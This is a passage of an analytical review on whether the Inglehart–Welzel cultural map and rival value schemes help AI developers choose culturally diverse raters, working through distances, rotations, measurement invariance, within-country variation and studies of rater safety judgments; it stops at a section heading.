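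Quadrants at least follow from the scores, but they hide distances. Britain and Canada were only 0.60 units apart in 1999–2001, yet fell in different quadrants because Britain was just above zero on the vertical axis and Canada just below. Spain and Sweden were 2.24 units apart but in the same quadrant. The quadrant also depends on where zero is set. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users, sorts individual survey respondents by whether their standardised scores are above or below zero, which is a different point from zero on the published scale. A respondent with a PC1 of −0.1 is on the survival side of a cut at PC1 = 0, but the rescaling formula puts them at x = 0.2, on the self-expression side of the map.

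### How much of the map an East–West label recovers

The scores make it possible to check how well an East–West label describes the differences on the map. The table uses the coordinates that *Exploring the Unknown* gives for six countries in 1999–2001. They are old, and anyone recruiting raters now should use the scores that the World Values Survey released in 2023, but they are good enough to show the method. The distance between two countries is the length of the straight line between them:

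distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

For Japan and Sweden, this is √((0.68 − 2.22)² + (1.84 − 1.60)²), or 1.56.

| Country | x (self-expression) | y (secular) | To Japan | To India | To Russia | To Egypt | To Sweden | To US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.68 | 1.84 | – | 2.65 | 2.65 | 3.58 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| India | −0.50 | −0.53 | 2.65 | – | 2.11 | 1.04 | 3.45 | 2.14 |
| Russia | −1.86 | 1.08 | 2.65 | 2.11 | – | 3.03 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
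| Egypt | −0.40 | −1.57 | 3.58 | 1.04 | 3.03 | – | 4.11 | 2.29 |
| Sweden | 2.22 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 3.45 | 4.11 | 4.11 | – | 2.21 |
| US | 1.64 | −0.53 | 2.56 | 2.14 | 3.85 | 2.29 | 2.21 | – |

Suppose we count Japan, India, Russia and Egypt as Eastern, and Sweden and the US as Western. Two Eastern countries are on average 2.51 units apart, while an Eastern and a Western country are 3.01 apart, so the label is somewhat informative. But Japan is closer to both Western countries than to any other Eastern country, and India and the US have the same score on the vertical axis.

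Averages of distances are hard to compare between schemes, so it helps to compute the share of variance that a label recovers. Take each country's distance from the average position of all six, square it and add up the six results. This gives a total of 20.97. Then do the same with each country's distance from the average of its own group, which gives 10.38 for the East and 2.44 for the West, or 12.82 together. The second figure is the variation that remains once the label is known:

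share recovered = 1 − (variation within groups / total variation) = 1 − 12.82 / 20.97 = 0.39

The East–West label accounts for 39% of the variation in countries' positions on the map. The share would be 100% if all Eastern countries were at one point and all Western countries at another. With so few countries, even a random division into two groups would account for 20% on average, so 39% is not much.

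The result also depends on how Russia is classified, since some people would call it Western. If Russia moves to the Western group, the share falls to 9% with the same survey answers, which is lower than a random division would usually give.

Six hand-picked countries could be misleading, and few people would group Egypt with Japan in practice. A fairer test uses the same published scores for all nine South and East Asian societies and 17 Western ones (the US, Canada and Western Europe, excluding Greece and the former East Germany). The East–West label now accounts for 42% of the variation, compared with 4% expected from a random division. It accounts for 72% on the horizontal axis but only 8% on the vertical one, because the Asian societies form two clusters. Japan, China and South Korea all score above 1 on the vertical axis, while Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the Philippines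 and Vietnam all score below −0.5.

An East–West panel would therefore be a reasonable way to get raters from countries that differ in trust, tolerance and material security, but a poor way to get a known mix of views on religion, authority or abortion.

Dividing the same 26 societies into quadrants captures 76% of the variation. Quadrants do better than the East–West label partly because they make four groups instead of two, and partly because they follow the map's own axes, which the label wasn't designed to match. The calculation also leaves out East–West differences that the ten questions don't measure, such as East Asians' greater ease with contradiction.

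## Are the map's two dimensions sound and comparable across countries?

A developer who recruits raters by map position has to assume that two numbers fairly summarise how national values differ, and that a score means the same thing in Pakistan as in Sweden. Researchers dispute both assumptions. Welzel has criticised the two dimensions in print, but he is also the most persistent defender of comparing countries on scores like these.

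### One dimension, two or three?

Researchers who summarise survey answers this way have to decide how many dimensions to keep. According to Beugelsdijk and Welzel (2018), in *Dimensions and Dynamics of National Culture*, the map's questions (20 by their count, though ten are enough to draw it) produce two dimensions only if the researcher asks for exactly two. Otherwise they produce one, because countries at the traditional end of one axis tend to be at the survival end of the other. Fog (2023), in *Two-Dimensional Models of Cultural Differences*, cites a similar finding by Inglehart from 2018, that a single factor accounts for 81% of the variation between countries on the most important value measures.

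Beugelsdijk and Welzel searched 237 survey questions on attitudes for ones whose national averages tracked Hofstede's dimensions, added some that Hofstede had already used, and kept 15. Across 63 countries, these formed three dimensions that together explain 72% of the variation: collectivism–individualism, duty–joy and distrust–trust. This suggests that one dimension isn't enough for a developer to list countries in order and recruit along the list.

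Four of the five items on the map's horizontal axis were among the 15, and they split across three dimensions. Acceptance of homosexuality went with individualism, happiness and the postmaterialist index went with joy, and trust in other people went with trust in politics and the courts. Beugelsdijk and Welzel put trust in people on the trust dimension for conceptual reasons, although it correlated more strongly with individualism (0.67) than with the trust dimension (0.49). *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility*, another analysis of the World Values Survey, has five dimensions in its title.

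The number of dimensions depends a good deal on which questions researchers include and for what purpose, so two is not a fact about the world, though it may be enough for choosing raters. But countries that are close together on the map may differ widely in, for example, their confidence in politicians and judges, which might well affect how people want a chatbot to talk about their government.

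### What rotation hides

Even with two dimensions, somebody has to decide which way the axes point. Turning them is like laying a new street grid over a town: every building gets a new address, but none of them moves. For a turn of 45 degrees, the new coordinates are

u = (x + y) / √2

v = (y − x) / √2

The table applies this to the six countries whose 1999–2001 scores appeared earlier. The new u axis runs from the bottom left of the map to the top right, and the v axis from the bottom right to the top left.

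| Country | x (self-expression) | y (secular) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.68 | 1.84 | 1.78 | 0.82 |
| India | −0.50 | −0.53 | −0.73 | −0.02 |
| Russia | −1.86 | 1.08 | −0.55 | 2.08 |
| Egypt | −0.40 | −1.57 | −1.39 | −0.83 |
| Sweden | 2.22 | 1.60 | 2.70 | −0.44 |
| US | 1.64 | −0.53 | 0.78 | −1.53 |

Japan and Sweden are 1.56 units apart on both the old and the new axes. They share a quadrant on the old axes, but on the new ones Sweden shares a quadrant with the US and Japan is alone in another. Rotating the axes would therefore change the groups for a developer who recruits by quadrant, but would not affect one who picks countries by distance.

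Fog argues that the usual rotation hides an important factor. Fog (2021), in *A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables*, found that measures from many separate studies of culture fall into two clusters. Fog's 2023 paper repeated the analysis with 92 measures from 33 studies covering 125 countries, and used a rotation that puts as much of the variation as possible on one factor. That factor explained 34% of the variation. It runs from poor and war-torn countries to the welfare states of northern Europe, and correlates at 0.74 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But it captures more than development, since 54 of the measures still correlated with it when Fog held the index constant.

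The other factor explained 15% of the variation. It has East Asian countries at one end and mostly Latin American countries at the other, the same contrast Krys and colleagues found in how people describe themselves. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses varimax rotation, which spreads the variation more evenly between the axes, so each axis mixes the development factor with the East Asian one. On the published map, Fog traces the development factor from the bottom left to the top right and the East Asian factor from the Confucian countries at the top to the Latin American ones at the bottom.

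Part of the East–West contrast therefore remains in the map, but Latin America is at the far end, with Europe and the English-speaking countries in between. The six countries in the table provide a partial check. The u axis captures 61% of the variation in their positions, more than either original axis, and puts Sweden at the top and Egypt at the bottom. The v axis separates Japan from the US, but Russia is much further out than Japan, so a developer could not use this axis to measure how East Asian a country's values are.

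The East Asian factor also calls for caution. Researchers designed several of the measures to capture East Asian culture, which makes such a factor more likely to appear. Fog adds that East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers in surveys, which may have contributed. Three further factors explained 11%, 6% and 6% of the variance but showed no clear pattern.

*Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) reports that several published models, including Inglehart's, are rotations of one another, and concludes that no placement of the axes is right or wrong. Fog disagrees, arguing that some placements are easier to explain by causes such as wealth or farming. A developer who only wants varied raters doesn't need to settle this if the sampling plan uses distances between countries, since rotation doesn't change them. It does change which countries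 fall in each quadrant, so a plan based on quadrants would depend on a rotation chosen for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Do the same answers mean the same thing everywhere?

The map compares national averages. That is safe only if people with the same attitude give the same answer wherever they live, a property that survey methodologists call measurement invariance. They write each answer, apart from random error, as

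answer = intercept + loading × attitude

A question's loading is how strongly answers to it follow the underlying attitude, and its intercept is the answer expected when that attitude is at zero. Suppose two women in different countries are equally permissive about sex and family life, both at 6 out of 10, and that the questions on abortion and homosexuality have an intercept of 0 in both countries. The abortion question has a loading of 1 in both countries, so both women answer 6. The homosexuality question has a loading of 1 in one country and 0.5 in the other, so one woman answers 6 and the other 3. Their averages are 6 and 4.5, so an index made from these two questions would show a difference in attitude that doesn't exist.

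Configural invariance, the least strict test, requires that the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Strictly speaking, only scalar invariance makes country averages comparable.

Most of the dispute has been about emancipative values, an index Welzel introduced in 2013 to succeed the map's horizontal axis. It uses 12 questions in four groups: autonomy, gender equality, choice (whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable) and voice (free speech and a say in decisions). In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods reported that the index was not comparable across countries. Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) extended their test from four of Welzel's cultural zones to all ten. The full index failed even the configural test, and in every zone at least one question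 was only weakly related to the others.

The choice questions did better. On the conventional test, a measure of fit fell from 1.000 to 0.911 when Sokolov required equal loadings, and to 0.557 when he also required equal intercepts. A fall of 0.01 usually counts as failure. On a newer test that tolerates small differences, the questions were comparable across the ten zones, and across individual countries in four of six survey waves. The worst-fitting countries in the other two waves, among them Algeria, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, all had Muslim majorities. In those countries, attitudes to homosexuality were only weakly related to attitudes to abortion and divorce.

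How much would this change a sample? Sokolov compared raw country scores on the choice questions with scores corrected for these differences. They correlated at between 0.91 and 0.94 in three of the four waves he compared, and at 0.82 in the wave of 1999–2004. Suppose a developer sorts countries into a more permissive half and a less permissive half. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped and correlate at r, then

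share of countries that change halves = 1/2 − arcsin(r) / π

This gives an error of about one country in eight for most waves and one in five for the worst. The error is real, but smaller than the one a developer makes by putting Brazil and Japan in the same group. It is likely to be concentrated in Muslim-majority countries, which a developer would need to cover the lower left of the map.

### The reply, and the replies to it

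Welzel and Inglehart answered Alemán and Woods in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argued that an index should be judged by whether national scores correlate as expected with other facts about those countries, such as how democratic they are, rather than by whether its questions correlate with one another within each country.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (*Non-invariance?*, 2023, first published online in 2021) added that much of the apparent failure comes from arithmetic. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers that average 5.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5. If they average 1.2, because nearly everyone says "never", the maximum is about 1.3. That leaves hardly any variation for the underlying attitude to explain, so the loading shrinks even if everybody understands the question in the same way.

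Two groups of critics replied. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, pointed out that methods exist for handling answers on a limited scale. They also objected to validating an index by its correlations with other variables, because those correlations are informative only if the scores are already comparable. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* accepts that invariance tests can mislead when the data break their assumptions, but uses simulations and survey data to argue that an expected correlation can result from bias. Welzel and his colleagues restated their case in *Against the Mainstream* (2023), and the two sides have not reached agreement.

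The arithmetic is correct and probably explains part of what Sokolov found in Muslim-majority countries. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because the full index failed even when Sokolov tested it with a method designed for ordered categories. The failure means that some unknown part of the gap between two countries' scores may not reflect a difference in values, but it doesn't show that the scores are useless.

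Welzel's criterion is more attractive to a developer than to a political scientist, because a developer has a narrower purpose. If map position predicts which responses people prefer, it is useful for recruiting raters whatever the loadings are. But the critics' warning still applies, because people in some countries may avoid the ends of every scale. They would then do so both in the values survey and when rating a chatbot from 1 to 100, and the two sets of answers would correlate for a reason unrelated to values. Asking raters to choose between two responses avoids most of this problem.

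### East Asia as a test case

Eduard Bomhoff and Mary Man-Li Gu questioned whether the horizontal axis makes sense in East Asia at all. In a research note whose abstract appears in Rudnev (2012), *Welzel and critics*, they reported that the shift towards tolerance, trust and postmaterialism is visible in many countries but not in East Asia, and that combining the three into one index works on average but not in that region. Welzel replied in *The Myth of Asian Exceptionalism* (2012) that their results were inconclusive and that the same survey data, properly examined, show the usual pattern in Asia.

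In a rejoinder, *East Asian Exceptionalism*, Gu and Bomhoff (2012) reported that in East Asia acceptance of homosexuality correlates with the other parts of the index in the opposite direction from the rest of the world. A reversed correlation is harder to dismiss than a weak one, because scores bunched at one end of the scale would weaken a correlation but not normally reverse it. The reversal would be weaker evidence if it were based on national averages, because East Asia has so few countries. *Inglehart-Welzel's Traditional vs. Rational index revisited* (2013) similarly finds that the vertical axis describes mainland Chinese values poorly, and proposes a five-question Confucian index of personal relationships instead.

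If Gu and Bomhoff are right, an East Asian country can be in the middle of the horizontal axis because its people score high on one component and low on another, while a country elsewhere is there because its people score near the middle on all of them. The two countries would appear close together but might disagree about a great deal. A developer can easily check for this by comparing countries on the separate questions before treating them as interchangeable.

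### Missing countries and ageing answers

The World Values Survey has covered almost 100 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, far more than any collection of preference data. But some of these countries lack answers that the map needs. The seventh wave has no data on whether people in Egypt, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan think homosexuality is justifiable. These are three of the five countries that Tao and colleagues had to drop.

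Instead of dropping countries with missing averages, a developer could estimate those averages from related questions. The supplement to *Individualism-Collectivism*, a reconstruction of Hofstede's best-known dimension, does this with four questions. Across the 89 countries with complete data, they explained 86% of the variation in answers about homosexuality. This method would keep Egypt on the map, with a wider margin of error. But Sokolov found that attitudes to homosexuality follow related attitudes least closely in some Muslim-majority countries, so the estimates may be least accurate for the countries where developers most need them.

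The survey answers are also getting old. The World Values Survey and the European Values Study agreed to collect data together from 2017 (World Values Survey Association, *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset*, 2021), and the last interviews in Tao and colleagues' data took place in 2022. The surveys interview adults, so nobody under 22 at the end of 2026 could have taken part. Young adults use chatbots a lot, and Beugelsdijk and Welzel found that younger generations are more individualistic and put more weight on joy than on duty.

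The age of the coordinates matters less for the order of countries than for the distances between them. Beugelsdijk and Welzel attribute about half of the variation in national values to lasting differences specific to each country, and these differences help keep the order stable. But they cite evidence from Welzel that countries already ahead on emancipative values, such as Sweden, have moved fastest. If that has continued, old coordinates would understate how far apart the two ends of the map are now.

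### Would another scheme choose different countries?

The main rivals differ in what they measure and, more importantly for a developer, in whom they measured it.

| Scheme | What it measures | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede | Six dimensions, including individualism, attitudes to hierarchy and long-term orientation | IBM employees in 1968–1973 for four dimensions, and the World Values Survey for the other two |
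| Schwartz | Basic values, including personal autonomy versus embeddedness in a group | Representative samples of the population only in Europe |
| GLOBE | National and organisational culture, including collectivism | People in business organisations |
| Emancipative values | Autonomy, equality, choice and voice | Representative samples from the World Values Survey |

Hofstede's scores are the weakest basis for a sample. He began with IBM subsidiaries in 72 countries but had 50 or more respondents in only 40. The questions behind his individualism score are about work goals such as training and good working conditions. His six dimensions are also not independent. When Beugelsdijk and Welzel analysed them across 62 countries, individualism and a dislike of hierarchy formed one dimension, and long-term orientation and restraint formed another. Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*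 recommends reading the scores as rough "climate maps" because people vary so much within a country.

According to Beugelsdijk and Welzel, the two main dimensions of Schwartz's scheme are the axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map turned by 45 degrees. A developer who chose countries by the distances between them would therefore pick much the same ones from either, if both had scores for the same countries.

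The supplement to *Individualism-Collectivism* compares how five measures of individualism or autonomy score the same 37 countries. One measure, which combines several indices from the World Values Survey, correlates at 0.92 with Schwartz's measure and 0.83 with GLOBE's, but only 0.70 with Hofstede's. Suppose a developer used the survey-based measure to split the 37 countries into a more and a less individualist half. By the formula above, about five countries would change halves if the developer switched to Schwartz's measure, and about nine would if the developer switched to Hofstede's.

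All of these comparisons run along the individualism dimension, which is close to Fog's development factor. The schemes differ more in whether they separate East Asia from Latin America, which Hofstede's individualism score puts on the same side. His long-term orientation dimension does separate them. *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (Minkov, Bond and colleagues, 2018) describes that dimension as running from East Asia to Africa and Latin America, and offers a more coherent replacement with new data from 54 countries. A developer worried that the map blurs this contrast could use those scores to check that a panel includes countries from both ends.

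## Can a country's place on the map stand in for a person's values?

A country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel map is an average, and few of its people are exactly average. A developer who recruits someone in Sweden because Sweden is at the top right of the map may get a devout Swede who wants more respect for authority. How often that happens depends on how much of the variation in values is within countries. On most of the measures below, more of the variation is within countries than between them.

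### What an average hides

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between two things among groups also holds among the people in those groups. William Robinson gave the classic warning about it in 1950. An invented case shows how it could mislead a developer who uses the example of the frail mother. In Country P, 80% of people are religious, and response A, the one about duty, is preferred by 60% of religious people and 70% of the rest. In Country S, 20% of people are religious, and A is preferred by 20% of religious people and 30% of the rest. Overall, 62% of people in P prefer A, compared with 28% in S, so support for A is higher in the more religious country. Yet within each country, religious people are less likely to prefer A than other people are. If the developer recruited only religious people in S, hoping to get answers like P's, support for A would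 fall from 28% to 20%.

Averaging is still legitimate, as Inglehart and Welzel point out. Nobody objects to income per head, which is also an average. But a pattern among countries needs a separate test among individuals. The map's two axes explain over 70% of the variation in the ten questions among countries, but only 39% among individuals. Two components would explain about 20% even if the ten questions were unrelated. The 39% also includes differences between countries, so the figure within one country is probably lower.

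People also vary around their country's average on any single value. Statisticians measure how much this matters by splitting the variance in two:

between-country share = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share is 100% if everyone within each country gives the same answer but countries differ, and 0% if all countries have the same average answer.

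Take two equally large countries whose averages differ by half a within-country standard deviation. Each average is 0.25 from the midpoint, so the variance between countries is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within them is 1, which makes the share 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 6%. Now pick one person at random from each country. The difference between their scores averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41. If scores are bell-shaped, the person from the higher-scoring country comes out ahead with probability

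Φ(0.5 / 1.41) = 0.64

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The developer would get the two people in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

| Gap between averages, in within-country standard deviations | Between-country share | Chance that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 64% |
| 1 | 20% | 76% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% |

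### How large is the country share?

Inglehart and Welzel say that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies", and that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, who are in the middle of the map. By the table, if we picked one person at random from each of two countries that far apart, the pair would be in the expected order between 76% and 92% of the time. The gaps on some questions are very large. For example, the share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% in one country to 98% in another.

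Their main evidence is an ellipse on the 2005–2007 map that shows the average standard deviation within a country. The ellipse covers a tiny part of the map, which makes countries look more uniform than they are. Even if it extends a full standard deviation from its center in every direction, it would contain only about 40% of a country's people, assuming scores on the two axes are normally distributed and uncorrelated. An ellipse containing 95% of them would have six times the area.

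Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Their data came from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 World Values Survey respondents in 62 countries. Only conformity showed the pattern one would expect if a culture were a set of shared values. A later analysis of 144,857 workers found that language group explained 7% to 17% of the variation in personal values, not significantly more than the 3% to 12% it explained in personality traits.

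The two sides were partly measuring different things. Schwartz's questions are about abstract priorities, such as how much someone cares about success or tradition. The map also uses opinions on abortion, homosexuality and national pride, which depend more on a country's politics and churches. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used a dataset with both kinds of question, the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel answered in 2023 and 2024. The researchers asked ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek the same questions. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered.

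They then gave every respondent an alignment score with each model. For one question, the score is

1 − (gap between the person's answer and the model's / number of options)

so neighbouring answers on a five-point scale score 0.8. The alignment score is the average over all the questions.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and between 15% and 22% for eight of the ten models. Fifteen other traits, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained about as much as country or somewhat less. Country and the other traits combined explained at most 42.8%, so in every model more than half of the variation was among people with the same country and the same fifteen traits.

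For six of the ten models, country explained much less on the 21 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire. This suggests that nationality predicts a rater's view of gay couples adopting children better than it predicts how much the rater values ambition or loyalty.

But the differences between countries barely shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to match the whole survey on all fifteen other traits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the national averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The gap between Sweden, which was closest to the models, and Bulgaria, the furthest away, was 0.09. The largest gap on any other trait was 0.05, between Protestants at one end and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians at the other. A developer therefore couldn't replace Bulgarian raters with Swedes of similar age, schooling and income.

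These percentages are only indirect estimates of how much values vary between countries. Two people can be equally far from a model in opposite directions and get the same score, so country might explain more of people's values than of their alignment scores. Mistral Large, the model with the lowest country share, tends to choose the middle of the scale, so its scores partly measure how extreme people's answers are. Europe also covers only part of the cultural map, so a study that included Pakistan and Japan might well find a larger country share.

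### Describing people by more than their country

If nationality is too coarse, a developer could combine it with other traits. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict World Values Survey answers from profiles of 11 traits, including age, income, occupation, education and religion. Country is still one of the 11, although they present the method as a move away from national labels. They also used the Inglehart–Welzel map to choose their ten training countries, with at least one from each of its four quadrants.

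Their method depends on people with the same profile agreeing. When they gave different answers to a question, the researchers dropped that profile for that question, which removed about 9% of the samples. One of their smaller models reached 47.9% accuracy this way, compared with 46.5% when they kept the majority answer. But about two-thirds of the samples had a profile that only one person had, so the "consensus" was that person's answer. Dropping profiles also discards disagreement within a population, which a developer needs to account for when measuring what that population prefers.

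The best trained model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, chose the right answer for 48.6% of the test items, which used profiles it had not seen. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 48.5%. A model given 11 facts about a person, including their country, was therefore still wrong more often than right, even though the test items came from the same filtered data. Accuracy was lowest on the questions that divided people most, where the choice of raters also matters most (the correlation between the spread of answers and accuracy was −0.86).

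The results were more encouraging in eight countries that were not in the training data, including Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam, where training improved the same model's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that traits such as religion and income have similar effects in different countries. Wightman and colleagues similarly found that, within Europe, a method that let each trait's effect vary by country predicted scores only slightly better than one that did not.

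Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, assume that people with the same demographic profile disagree. For each demographic group in a country, they have a language model write several different perspectives on a survey question, predict answers from each one, and average the results. They compared the predictions with real national answers using a distance measure where zero is a perfect match. For one model, Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.41 when they gave it only the nationality and 0.28 with their method. The predictions were slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. If the model had described each group accurately, weighting by population should have given better predictions, although the weights were approximate. Some of the improvement may come simply from making the predictions less uniform.

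Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) point out that demographic traits are only indirect proxies for values, and they build simulated respondents from survey answers about the values themselves. Measuring values directly is even easier with human raters, because a developer can ask each one the ten questions behind the map. The developer then doesn't have to decide which country to assign to a rater who was born in one and lives in another.

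### The case for national averages

Researchers who defend national averages accept that people vary. Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On “Nationology”*, argue that culture is by definition collective, so variation among individuals is the wrong test of it. They compare a nation to a gravitational field that holds its people in orbit around a central tendency. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". When they averaged World Values Survey responses by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation.

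Much of this is an effect of averaging. Suppose differences between countries account for 10% of the variance among individuals, and each town is a random draw of 50 people from its country. Averaging by town divides the variance within countries by 50, from 0.9 to 0.018, so the between-country share rises to 0.1 / 0.118, or 85%, even though individuals are no more like their compatriots than before. But the result would have been different if towns in the same country had disagreed strongly with one another, so it is good evidence that national averages aren't hiding very different regions.

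A country's position on the map describes an individual rater poorly, but it can describe a developer's panel of raters well if the panel resembles the country. When two countries' averages are half a standard deviation apart, a random person from the higher-scoring country outscores a random person from the other 64% of the time. With random panels of 50 people from each country, the higher-scoring country's panel has the higher average 99% of the time.

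Real panels are often better educated than the public, but that may matter less than expected. In the surveys of 2005–2007, Inglehart and Welzel found that university-educated Americans were 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans, and almost four times as far from university-educated Japanese. Countries' positions are also stable from one survey wave to the next, with scores correlating at 0.95 on the survival–self-expression axis and 0.92 on the traditional–secular axis.

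Akaliyski and colleagues go further, saying that ethnic, linguistic, religious and demographic groupings add almost nothing to what nations already explain. This is hard to reconcile with the European study, in which adding fifteen traits to country improved the predictions considerably, but that study predicted people's closeness to a language model rather than their values. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, argue that comparing societies and comparing individuals' minds are separate traditions with different goals, and that confusing them has slowed progress. Developers need both kinds of comparison because they choose countries but collect preferences from individuals.

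### Comparing whole distributions

A developer can also compare countries without reducing each one to a single point on a map. In 2020, Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a measure of cultural distance that uses the full spread of answers in each country. They adapted it from a measure of genetic distance and calculated it from the answers of 170,247 people in 85 nations, according to *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, which uses the measure.

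The genetic measure is called F_ST. For a yes-or-no question, with p₁ and p₂ for the shares who say yes in two equally weighted countries and p̄ for their average, its simplest form is

F_ST = ((p₁ − p₂) / 2)² / (p̄(1 − p̄))

If 70% say yes in one country and 30% in the other, F_ST is 0.2² / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.16. This is the same between-country share as before, calculated from answers instead of scores.

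The distances from the US in that study ranged from 0.025 to 0.192. If half of two countries' combined population agreed with a statement, the smallest distance would mean that 58% agreed in one country and 42% in the other, and the largest would mean 72% and 28%. So even the country furthest from the US shares most of its range of opinion with Americans. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* cites distances of up to 0.12 within a single country, from the same work by Muthukrishna and colleagues. Some groups within one country are therefore further apart than the US is from the country closest to it.

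*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* uses each country's distance from the US, as many studies of this kind do. Two countries that are equally far from the US may be very different from each other, so a developer would need the distances between every pair of countries on the list.

Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, trained models to guess which of two countries a World Values Survey respondent came from. They used the results to measure cultural distances from the US and from China, which agreed with earlier measures. If two countries differ by half a standard deviation on one question, a guess based on that question is right 60% of the time. With 40 such questions, all unrelated, it would be right 94% of the time. Answers to real questions are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but combining many questions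 can still make nationality easy to guess even when the two countries' answers to each one overlap heavily. A developer choosing raters has to guess the other way, from nationality to answers. Given one person from each country, guessing that the person from the higher-scoring country scores higher on any one of those 40 questions would be right only 64% of the time.

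## Does map position predict how people judge AI output?

Recruiting raters by map position makes sense only if people's views on the topics in values surveys, such as God, abortion and trust, are connected to how they judge chatbot answers and pictures. Saakyan and colleagues tested this most directly, using ratings of how safe or harmful something is, and found a real but weak connection. In their results, none of the three ways of describing map position (cultural zones, continuous scores and quadrants) is clearly better than the others at predicting the ratings.

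### Eight sets of ratings

The researchers looked for safety datasets that record both where raters come from and their demographics, such as age, gender and ethnicity. Of 1,062 candidates, only eight qualified.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Whether text is offensive | 4,309 | 21, by residence |
| Severity | How upsetting various harmful topics are | 1,416 | 8, by residence |
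| PRISM | Whether their own chatbot conversations were safe | 1,303 | 69, by birth |
| CREHate | Whether text is toxic | 1,039 | 5, by nationality |
| DIVE | Whether AI-generated images are harmful | 636 | 50, by birth |
| NLPositionality | Whether text is hate speech | 505 | 16, by longest residence |
| CulturalFrames | Whether AI-generated images are stereotyped | 379 | 10, by birth |
| DICES-990 | Whether chatbot conversations are safe | 119 | 2, by residence |

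Only PRISM, DIVE, CulturalFrames and DICES are about AI output. None of the ratings is a choice between candidate responses, so they are indirect evidence about the comparisons developers use to train reward models. Culture may affect judgments of how blunt an answer should be, or whether it should start from duty, more or less than it affects judgments of offensiveness.

The datasets' designs also make it hard to compare raters across cultures. In NLPositionality, 97% of the raters belong to one cultural zone. In CulturalFrames, raters from each country judged a separate set of images, so if Iranian raters find more stereotypes than Canadian ones, the reason may be that image generators stereotype Iran more. PRISM has a similar problem because everyone judged their own conversations.

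### Separating the rater from the item

Some raters are strict and some items are plainly worse than others, so a comparison of raw averages could mislead. The researchers used multilevel models, which estimate both effects at once. Their base model for a rating on a numerical scale is

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + e_ij

where H_ij is the rating that rater i gives item j, β₀ is the overall average, u_i is how much stricter than average the rater is, v_j is how much worse than average the item is, and e_ij is what remains. For yes-or-no ratings, the same sum without e_ij predicts the log odds of "unsafe". A second model adds a term for the rater's cultural zone:

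H_ij = β₀ + β_zone(i) + u_i + v_j + e_ij

If zones matter, the zone term explains some of the variation counted as individual strictness in the base model, so the variance of u_i falls. A third model replaces the zone with age, gender and (where available) ethnicity, and a fourth includes all of these and the zone.

Adding terms always improves the fit to the data at hand, even if the terms are useless. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) charges for them:

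AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of quantities the model estimates, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed ratings. A lower AIC is better. In PRISM, the zones add seven quantities, which raises the AIC by 14, but the better fit lowers it by 21.3, so it falls by 7.3 overall. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as negligible.

Zones improved on the base model in six of the eight datasets, all except NLPositionality and CREHate. More usefully, they also improved on the demographic model in six, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. DIVE's raters all lived in the UK or the US but were born in 50 countries. Their zone of birth predicted their ratings, but it added nothing once the model included their ethnicity, age and gender.

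These results look more certain than they are because the models have no term for country, so they treat two Indian raters as no more alike than any two raters from the same zone. CulturalFrames spreads ten countries over seven zones, so at least four zones contain a single country. In those zones, a "zone effect" could come from anything particular to that country, including how participants understood the instructions or which company recruited them. D3 has 4,309 raters, but the relevant sample size for judging whether a country's place on the map predicts its people's ratings is its 21 countries.

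### How large is the effect?

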